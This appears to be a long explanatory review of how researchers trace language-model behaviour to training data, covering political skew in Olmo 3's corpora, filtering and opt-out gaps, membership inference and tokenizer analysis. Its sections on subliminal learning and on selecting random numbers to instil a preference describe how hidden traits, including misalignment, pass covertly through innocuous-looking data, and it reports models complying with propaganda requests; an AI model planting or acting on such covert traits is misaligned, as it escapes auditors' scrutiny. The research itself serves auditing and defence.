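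But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. Training on many wrong sums made the model worse in other ways, yet a wrong sum does not look evil, so a filter that examines the text does not flag it, and a human reader would have the same difficulty.

These experiments covered only fine-tuning data and two traits, evil and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Tracing a political slant this way would require a direction that represents the slant and little else. If the slanted text used to find the direction were also more formal than the text it was compared with, formal documents would rank higher even if they weren't slanted.

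Researchers often trace answers to fine-tuning data because these datasets are small enough to score in full, but they can explain only part of a model's behaviour. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would help with political abuse, using 585 prompts on subjects such as propaganda, surveillance and the falsification of history. According to one automatic judge, Mistral-7B complied with 62.5 per cent of the requests about falsifying history, compared with 1.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Tracing such answers to fine-tuning data might explain why a model complied instead of refusing, but it couldn't explain where the model learned to write propaganda, which was probably in pretraining.

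### Counting political documents

A slant may come from the proportions of different kinds of content in the whole corpus, in which case no short list of documents will explain it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured those proportions in the training data of three open models.

The team drew 500,000 documents at random from Olmo 3's pretraining data, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Their sampling program reads the corpus once. It keeps the first 500,000 documents, then admits document number i with probability 500,000/i. Each newly admitted document replaces a random one from the current sample, so every document in the corpus has the same chance of ending up in the final sample. Removing non-English text left 473,837 documents. The team took smaller samples from the other datasets, but used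 all of Olmo 3's preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers.

Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered both non-political text and political text that took no clear side.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
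| Olmo 3, middle stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, instruction examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The direction of this skew is more certain than its size. In a test on news articles labelled by people, the two models correctly classified 75 per cent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher. They could also be lower if the models mislabelled neutral text. About 94 per cent of the pretraining sample is neutral, and if the models had wrongly marked 1 per cent of it as left-leaning, those errors would make up a quarter of the left-leaning total. Ceron and colleagues also estimated the skew without a classifier, using the known leanings of news sites in three of the corpora,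 and found the same direction.

The preference ratio is the hardest to interpret. The effect of preference training depends on how the better and worse answers in each pair differ, which a count of documents does not measure. A ratio above 1 also does not establish a bias without a standard for comparison, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue that the two sides should be equal.

### Do the models lean the same way?

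To compare the data with the models, the team used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare. It put each statement to the models in 72 versions, including paraphrases and negations, and sampled 30 answers to each. From these answers, it scored every model between −1 and 1 on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and the environment. It gave the documents as a group comparable scores, based on how many supported or opposed each policy.

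Across the eight issues, the correlation between Olmo 3's pretraining data and the pretrained model's answers was 0.92. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. With only eight issues, the margins of error are wide. For Olmo 3, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.62 and 0.99.

A correlation like this compares patterns and ignores their strength. A model would score a perfect 1 if its stance were exactly twice as strong as the corpus's on every issue. It also says little about which corpus mattered, because the four pretraining datasets resemble each other so closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. If one corpus correlates at 0.92 with a model's answers and at 0.96 with a second corpus, the second corpus must correlate with those answers at

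0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

or more. Olmo 3's answers would therefore match a typical rival's corpus quite well, even though the model had never trained on it.

Ceron and colleagues describe their finding as an association, which doesn't show that changing the data would change the answers proportionally. In other experiments, adding planted examples or state news to the training data changed models' political answers, so the data plausibly has an effect here too. Measuring that effect for Olmo 3 would require training models with the same recipe on data with different mixes of political content.

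### Pretraining or post-training?

The pretrained Olmo 3 already had a statistically clear stance on six of the eight issues, and post-training changed the strength of its stances but not their direction. The instruction examples contained a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data, but they were more one-sided, with a significantly stronger stance on five issues. The correlation between data and answers rose only slightly, from 0.91 for the middle stage to 0.96 after instruction training. Ceron and colleagues infer that pretraining already establishes the match between data and answers.

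This is the best reading of the evidence on the slant's direction. The comparison of strength is less reliable, because pretrained models follow instructions badly, which may partly explain their weak scores. Pretraining and post-training also pushed the same way in Olmo 3, so its post-training data might have produced a similar slant in a model that didn't already have one. Of the three model families, only Olmo 3 had data for every stage.

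Changing the data at one stage of training would separate the two explanations. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* considers such a test for odd habits of Google's Gemini models, such as expressing distress when told repeatedly that they are wrong, or doubting that the year is 2026. A habit locked in by pretraining should reappear even when the developer fine-tunes the model on answers from an entirely different model. Fine-tuning several pretrained models on the same data would show how much the slant depends on pretraining.

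### Traits in meaningless data

Fine-tuning data often contain answers written by another language model, and these can transmit a trait without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this in four steps, which a summary published by Anthropic sets out:

1. Start with a base model and turn a copy of it into a "teacher" with some trait, such as a love of owls, by instructing or fine-tuning it.
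2. Have the teacher produce narrow, unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the "student", on what is left, and test it for the trait.

Students trained on the owl-loving teacher's numbers named owls as their favourite animal much more often. The team trained a comparison group on numbers from the base model without the instruction, to check that number training alone was not responsible. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the data was code or worked maths problems. Misalignment passed on in the same way, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

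Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that meaningful references to the trait may have survived the filter, Scientific American reports. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were associated with a trait. Stronger evidence against Hickok's explanation comes from training a different student model. If the numbers contained a coded reference to owls, other capable models should pick it up too, but the effect disappeared when the researchers trained a model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the same data, according to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*. The teacher and student generally have to share a base model for the trait to pass between them.

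A little algebra shows why. Let θ be the base model's parameters and θ + Δ the teacher's, with Δ small. The student starts at θ. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step of size η that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this movement with Δ is

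η |JΔ|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text therefore moves the student partly in the direction the teacher had moved, or at worst at right angles to it. If Δ came from a training step that strengthened a love of owls, the student's step will usually strengthen it too. The input plays no part in the argument except through J, so it can be a list of numbers. When the teacher comes from a different base model, Δ includes all the differences between two unrelated networks, and the argument fails.

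Training data can pass on a trait without resembling anything a person would write. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah report that a small network trained on pure noise can inherit its teacher's ability to recognise handwritten digits if the two began with the same random parameters. They also cite an earlier proof that this transfer is guaranteed when the teacher's learning rate is small enough.

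The proof doesn't guarantee a large effect in practice. The simple argument above also doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only given an instruction, because the instruction didn't change its parameters. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* calls the effect very brittle, since any one of many experimental choices can remove it, and says nobody can yet reliably predict which traits will transfer.

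*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports preliminary experiments with lists of random numbers and no teacher model. Long and Paulo used influence scores to estimate which numbers would push a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. Retraining showed that the selection did change the model's stated preference. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. Their effect depended on the parameters of the model that learned from them, so an auditor could not look up a fixed meaning for each number.

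### Finding a hidden trait

Investigators usually notice a trait first and then look for its cause. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda instead tried to identify a hidden trait from the data without knowing what it was. They were prompted partly by an experiment in which a model picked up political censorship, among other traits, from training on another model's answers, even after the experimenter removed the documents that obviously displayed the censorship.

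Rosser and colleagues worked with datasets of ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden favourable attitude to a particular subject, along with clean versions for comparison. They report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the hidden trait. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written digest of the work, the four subjects were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and GradDiff turned up themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. Faint traces of the subject apparently survived in these answers, which makes them an easier target than lists of numbers.

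The digest also compares ways of choosing which answers to replace with clean ones, when only 1 per cent could be replaced:

| How the answers were chosen | How often the student mentioned the subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model that read them | 54% |
| By MAGIC, which traces effects back through training | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, the team's new method | 31% |

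Reading was only slightly better than chance, while following the effects of training roughly halved the rate. An auditor who saw the answers SwapMagic selected might have found nothing wrong with them.

Barlark reports that Rosser and colleagues call their test unrealistically favourable because it makes the effects of small changes to the data unusually easy to estimate. The methods were also slow and expensive, and early results in more realistic settings were negative. Real training data lack a clean copy of every document.

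### When reading the documents helps

Reading training documents works best when individual ones openly express the bias, as partisan editorials and insults do. Subtracting a matched answer or scoring against the trait makes these easier to find, and a reader can then judge whether they plausibly explain the model's behaviour.

An auditor who reads documents one at a time can easily miss a slant in their proportions. In a random sample of 100 political documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data, about 64 would lean left and 36 right, but each might look unremarkable. The auditor would have to count them to notice the skew, and someone would have to retrain a model on a different mixture to learn whether the skew affected the model's behavior.

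Some documents produce a trait without displaying it, so reading them can mislead an auditor. Wrong sums or random numbers at the top of a ranked list are often scoring errors, because the scores are noisy, but the experiments on maths mistakes and number sequences show that such examples can also cause the trait. The only way to be sure is to delete or replace them and retrain the model.

For text written by a language model, it may be more useful to know which model wrote it. Subliminal transfer mostly requires a shared base model, so a developer who suspects it can replace the text with an unrelated model's answers to the same prompts and see whether the trait disappears. The developer needs records of where synthetic text came from, which for K2-Horizon's pretraining text would have to cover about 10 trillion tokens.

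## How can one find what the training data leave out?

As the dam example showed, attribution methods can't score documents that are missing from the corpus. Influence functions can do slightly more, because they can estimate how adding a given text, such as a villager's account, would change the answer. Grosse and colleagues scored invented sentences this way. But somebody has to find or write the villager's account first, and influence functions can't show that it is missing.

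Auditors look for gaps in training data indirectly. They can compare the corpus with an outside reference, such as a census, or with the raw text from before filtering. They can check whether a model's accuracy is lower on subjects that few documents mention. If they have some of the missing text, they can add it, retrain the model and see what changes. Which comparison works depends on the stage at which the text was lost.

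### What the crawler never collects

A corpus starts with the web's imbalances in language and region. English made up 42.08 per cent of a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, and Russian, the next most common language, made up 6.48 per cent, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America averaged less than 0.2 per cent.

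English text is also unevenly spread across countries. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, an English corpus of 156 billion tokens made from one month of Common Crawl. For every 10,000 pages on servers in the United States, they found about 340 in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, so the gap in where pages were written is probably smaller. The counts come from the finished corpus, so they also reflect filtering.

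State censorship is the hardest gap to measure. If a censor deletes a page before the crawler arrives, the page is missing from the raw text too, so comparing the corpus before and after filtering can't reveal the deletion. Researchers can still count what states publish. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matches web addresses to extract 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora made from Common Crawl. This shows how much official text a model could learn from, but not what critics would have written without censorship.

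### Early audits of filters

Filters are easier to audit because anyone with the raw text can see what they remove. C4's filter discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31 per cent belonged to groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. In a small hand check of removed pages, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

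The team also sorted documents by dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places they were sent from. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the documents classified as African American English and 32 per cent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of the White-aligned English ones.

An invented example shows how unequal removal changes a dialect's share. Suppose a dialect makes up 2 per cent of 10,000 raw documents, and a filter drops 40 per cent of the dialect's documents but 10 per cent of the rest:

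| Stage | Dialect documents | Other documents | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |
| After one filter | 120 | 8,820 | 1.3% |
| After another filter with the same removal rates | 72 | 7,938 | 0.9% |

Each filtering pass keeps 60% of the dialect documents and 90% of the others, so the ratio of dialect to other documents falls by a third. Someone who sees only the finished corpus can't tell whether the dialect was always rare or the filters made it so.

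Quality classifiers select text more subtly. To choose web text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

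The individual effects were modest. With other factors equal, an entirely urban county would score about 7 percentage points above an entirely rural one, and doubling local home values added 1 point. Together, all the factors explained about 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, so part of the difference between schools may come from what their students write about. The scores also corresponded poorly to other kinds of quality. News from reliable and unreliable outlets scored equally well, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored below fan fiction.

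In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 10.3 million websites, using the sites' "about" pages to learn who ran them. They tested ten filters for quality or for English. When they removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, their copy of the GPT-3 classifier discarded 33 per cent of the pages by home inspectors. When they kept only the top tenth, it retained 38 per cent of the pages by news correspondents. They concluded that some quality filters select pages largely by subject matter.

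One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained personal or place names that the detector misclassified as another language, while others did mix languages. The true loss may be larger, because another detector had already classified all the tested pages as English. Unexpectedly, the filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, and a country's filter scores had no significant relationship with its economic output.

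### Filters in current use

Newer corpora use different filters, but the imbalance persists. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in 12 public corpora. Its share ranged from 0.18 per cent of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value. FineWeb itself had about 0.03 per cent, so selecting educational pages cut the share roughly thirtyfold.

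Even these counts are probably too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 documents that the software had labelled as African American Language. Among the documents with the highest scores, they found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. About half the texts that did have the features did not seem to come from a native speaker, and some were company advertisements imitating the dialect. A corpus can therefore lack a community's own writing even when it contains text that resembles the community's language.

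Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters, and 13 gave African American Language lower scores than White Mainstream English. Text length may explain some of the difference, because the African American texts were about a third shorter on average and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all model-based filters score longer pages higher. The C4 blocklist reduced the dialect's share from 0.11 to 0.07 per cent, so most of the shortage existed before that filtering. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

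Filters can remove text about a group as well as text by its members. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (systems that block unwanted output from a finished model) on web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. These systems disproportionately flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. They tended to react to words found on blocklists but often missed private information and explicit hate speech. A developer who uses both kinds of system may therefore remove text about a group from the training data and then suppress mentions of that group in the model's answers.

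Some rules exclude text regardless of its meaning. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps used for FineWeb, which include discarding any page where at least 67 per cent of the lines have fewer than 30 characters. This removes menus and link lists, but it would also remove a page of poetry with short lines. Other filters block whole websites. The UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control internet access, has an adult section with about 3.7 million records. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) notes that this section can include social networks where only some users post adult material.

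Removing duplicates can increase a minority's share of the training data. If 200 newspapers reprint a ministry's press release and one villager posts a letter, deleting the extra copies changes the ratio of press releases to letters from 200:1 to 1:1. But it also discards evidence of how widely people repeated a claim.

### Publishers who opt out

Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that 60.0 per cent of reputable news sites with such a file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. Popularity alone does not explain the difference. If crawlers obey, reliable news will make up a smaller share of new corpora. The files may not always reflect a publisher's decision, because publishing software or search-optimisation tools generate at least a tenth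 of them.

Older text shows how much later crawls could miss. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that more than 20 per cent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that barred Common Crawl from the same pages by August 2025. Even so, the share of FineWeb text that met the threshold for educational value rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards.

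*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested the effect of opt-outs by training models from scratch with and without the sites that had opted out. General knowledge barely declined, even without 1,158 news publishers, but models trained without the opted-out sites were worse at handling structured information and easier to mislead with false claims. The general knowledge tests don't measure whether the models described a disputed event differently, which is what matters for hidden bias.

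When publishers opt out of AI use, tests can lose the questions that would reveal the resulting gaps in a model's knowledge. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revised a test of factual knowledge that includes obscure facts found on very few websites. It dropped 809 of 2,664 questions to respect publishers' restrictions on AI use of the reference pages. The revised test is therefore a weaker measure of whether a model knows the facts it is most likely to miss because of such restrictions.

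### Why developers filter anyway

An unfiltered corpus is no more neutral than a filtered one, because it gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most pages, including spammers and pornographers. Filtering also removes text that harms the people it depicts. Deas and colleagues found that C4's blocklist had lowered the proportion of African American Language texts that annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. The annotators still considered at least a quarter of the remaining texts stereotyped and at least a quarter unsuitable, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

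Filtering can also improve performance, depending on how the developer defines quality. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu beat models trained on unfiltered data on three sets of questions, including one drawn from exams. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports a German test in which one quality classifier improved the model, while another, trained to favour textbook-like pages, gave no improvement over unfiltered text.

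These gains justify filtering, but the filter may still have excluded valuable text. Exam questions test textbook knowledge and seldom contain African American Language, so a developer who tunes a filter to raise exam scores won't see them drop when the filter removes text in that language. A fairer test would include questions by and about the people whose text the filter tends to discard.

### Fewer documents, fewer facts

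*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studies how scarcity affects answers by counting the documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. In a hand check of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33 per cent contained the answer and another 27 per cent had some relevant information.

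The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25 per cent of factual questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when they contained around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, a filter that removed 40 per cent of the documents about a subject would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, while a subject with a hundredth of the usual coverage would lose about 20.

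When people had the relevant text in front of them, they did slightly better on rare questions than on common ones, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of C4, and trained a new model. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on those that had few, because the original model had rarely learned those answers.

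They estimated that 2022 models would need to grow to about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Such a long extrapolation deserves little weight, but the problem has persisted through several generations of larger models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds that models still fail persistently on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge, even as average performance improves.

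The study does not cover complete omissions, because the team discarded any question with no relevant documents, assuming that its software had failed to match the names. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research that found correct answers even when the two names in a fact never appeared together in the training text, probably because the model guessed a common answer or drew on related facts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the corpus covers a subject.

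In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two OLMo 2 models, replaced documents in the next stretch of training data and repeated that stretch. Removing the documents that named both the subject and the object of a fact reduced learning, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline of always giving the most common answer. To stop the models from learning the facts at all, the team had to remove every document that named either one, which meant replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the data. Moving relevant documents into an earlier stretch made the models learn the facts sooner, which shows that adding text can fill a gap.

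The same approach worked on a social bias. The models interpreted sentences more accurately when a pronoun matched the stereotype for a profession, such as "he" for a developer. Swapping the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions reduced the difference. Both results come from early in pretraining, so they don't show how much text it would take to correct a finished model.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) took removal much further by replacing nearly all the names in a corpus with labels such as PERSON184. They then trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on the altered corpus. Without reference text, the largest model's accuracy on one set of factual questions was 3.8 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for a model trained on the original corpus. When both were given a relevant passage, the model trained on the altered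 corpus did slightly better, at 49.8 per cent against 46.8.

The collapse is less informative than it looks because the researchers' procedure also replaces the names in the questions, so a model asked where PERSON1 was born cannot know who is meant. The results with a passage are more useful because they show that a model can handle facts missing from its training data if the prompt includes them. Web search can fill some gaps this way, but only if somebody has published the missing account.

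To explain a loss of accuracy in its Persian experiments, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* suggests that a model may forget a fact it learned in English after repeatedly seeing the subject's name in Persian sentences that don't state the fact. If so, a hundred articles that mention the dam but omit a fact about it could do more harm than having no articles about the dam.

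### Compared with what?

To call a group under-represented in a corpus, one needs a standard to compare the corpus with, and another corpus is a poor standard. Kandpal and colleagues compared how often five corpora covered the same trivia facts and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora, even though different teams had collected them. A subject missing from one of these corpora is therefore likely to be missing from the others.

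Population statistics are independent of the web, but using them still requires choices. Deas and colleagues compared corpora with the population of the United States. A corpus meant for English speakers worldwide would need different proportions, and not every African American uses the dialect. The results also depend on the cut-off. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compares countries' shares of image captions with their real-world shares and uses a threshold of 1.5, while earlier work used 3 to identify extreme erasure. A country with half its expected share would count as under-represented with a threshold of 1.5 but not with a threshold of 3.

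Missing records make such comparisons less certain. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets, has no entries explicitly linked to 39 of 197 countries. The paper treats this as a gap in documentation, because those countries may have datasets that the catalogue doesn't list.

Communities don't always want more of their text in the training data. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would rather be left out, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting a community's text without its consent can threaten people's privacy. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Those users may still need a chatbot that understands their dialect, which requires training text in that dialect even if the chatbot never writes in it.

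Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is general-purpose, because every selection favours some kinds of language over others. Headcounts alone can't determine how much coverage each group should get. Suppose the dam displaced 2,000 villagers and brought electricity to two million people. By headcount, the villagers would deserve 0.1 per cent of the 403 articles, which is less than half an article, so their three articles over-represent them about sevenfold. If coverage should instead reflect how much each person lost or gained, three articles are far too few. An auditor who reports a gap should therefore state the standard used to measure it, so that others can dispute that standard as well as the count.

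## What can outsiders learn about a model whose data are secret?

Every attribution method described so far needs the training corpus, and most also need the model's parameters. The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots release neither, for economic and proprietary reasons, according to Hohensinner and colleagues.

Outsiders' options depend on their access. An ordinary user sees only the text of the answers. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama has the parameters but not the corpus. An inspector inside the company could have both, and anyone who studies an open-data model already does.

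### Finishing a known passage

A memorisation probe gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it writes the rest. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which an ordinary user can run. The user takes 100 tokens of text, prompts the model with the first 50, and counts a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

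Ahmed and colleagues tested whether chatbots would reproduce whole books. They gave a chatbot the opening words of a novel, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent and Grok 3 70.3 per cent, but most of the team's attempts across eleven books still in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less.

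A long exact match is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, unless the text is formulaic enough to guess. A failed probe is weak evidence that the passage was absent, because a model may not reproduce everything it was trained on. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that extraction becomes possible when text leaves a strong enough imprint on the parameters, which happens for some works in some models. Safeguards may also stop a chatbot from reproducing text it has memorised. A probe would probably not recover a villager's letter that appeared once in the training data.

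### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so an unusually low loss suggests that a text was among them. But a model also has a low loss on predictable text outside its training data, so most methods correct for predictability. One of the simplest, Zlib, divides the model's perplexity on the text by the text's size after ordinary file compression. If the result is below a chosen threshold, the researcher concludes that the text was in the training data.

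*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting training texts on OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public. It compared training texts with unseen texts matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. On pretraining data, Zlib, one of the methods, scored 0.59.

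An AUC of 0.68 is too low to support a claim that a model was trained on a particular page. If the scores for training texts and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of unseen texts catches only about 16 per cent of training texts. The methods also need the model's token probabilities, which Ahmed and colleagues could not get from the commercial services they studied.

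The main source of error in testing whether a model trained on a text is comparing texts that differ in some way unrelated to training, such as their date. One popular test set used older Wikipedia articles as the training texts and articles written after the model's training as the unseen ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text from before 2023 that the model had never trained on. A leading method still labelled this text as training data, with an AUC of 0.7. When the training and unseen texts came from the same period, its AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance, because it had been detecting the age of the text.

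*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, which never query the model, did far better than published membership tests on the same test sets. Shi and colleagues found that deliberately mismatching the texts shifted AUCs by up to 0.42. Mismatched texts are a serious problem for anyone testing whether a developer used a newspaper's archive, because often the only articles the model certainly hasn't seen are those published after training ended.

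### Testing a whole collection

Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many texts:

1. An author supplies published texts that the developer may have used, and unpublished texts of the same kind, such as drafts.
2. The investigator splits each set in half.
3. Using the first halves, the investigator computes many membership scores for each text and fits a formula that separates published from unpublished texts.
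4. The investigator applies the formula to the second halves and tests whether the published texts look more like training data than chance would explain.

Suppose training shifts the average score by 0.4 standard deviations, which is hard to see in a single text. With 1,000 texts in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so the shift is nearly nine standard errors and easy to detect. But a sample this large also makes small differences unrelated to training detectable. If drafts are slightly rougher than published work and this shifts the score by 0.1, the difference is still more than two standard errors and could be mistaken for evidence that the developer trained on the published work.

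On Pythia models, where Maini and colleagues could compare training text with held-out text from the same sources, dataset inference detected the training text from every source and gave no false positives. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three dataset-level methods on 25 models and found much worse results, with only 201 of 335 correct. Dataset inference wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 models had trained on parts of two benchmarks, possibly because those parts differed in style or difficulty from the parts used for comparison. Zarzecki and colleagues call the results suggestive, not definitive, for models from Google, Alibaba and Meta with undisclosed training data.

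Suitable unseen text is hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that authors rarely hold any back, and that a dishonest author could supply mismatched text to frame a developer. It proposes generating artificial text for comparison. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried this with 2,000 documents per source, only 12 of 32 results were correct, compared with 23 when the text generator was trained on nearly all the available data.

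Some newer tests for whether a collection of text was in a model's training data don't need token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) trains some reference models with the collection and others without it, then checks which group's answers are closer to the suspect model's. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how much its answers on the rest change. Even a correct positive result shows only that the collection was in the training data.

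### What a tokenizer reveals

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish the tokenizers of otherwise secret models so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the mix of languages in the text used to build a tokenizer.

Most tokenizers start with single bytes, which in English are single characters. A program merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The published list of merges is in order, so each entry shows which pair was most frequent at that step.

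Suppose a tokenizer's text was a mixture of English and Spanish, and sample texts give these invented counts per thousand characters:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| th | 24 | 0 |
| de | 6 | 21 |
| ue | 2 | 12 |
| ou | 8 | 1 |

Let a be the English share. If "th" was merged before "de", then 24a must be at least 6a + 21(1 − a), so a is at least 0.54. If "ue" was later merged before "ou", then 2a + 12(1 − a) must be at least 8a + (1 − a), so a is at most 0.65. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Sample texts never match the real data exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore look for the mixture that violates them least.

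In trials where the tokenizer's text mixed ten languages in known proportions, the estimates were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. The error rose to about 1.7 points when the sample text came from Wikipedia and the tokenizer's text came from the wider web. The estimates also got worse when a language was missing from the samples. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39 per cent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3.2 per cent for GPT-3.5's.

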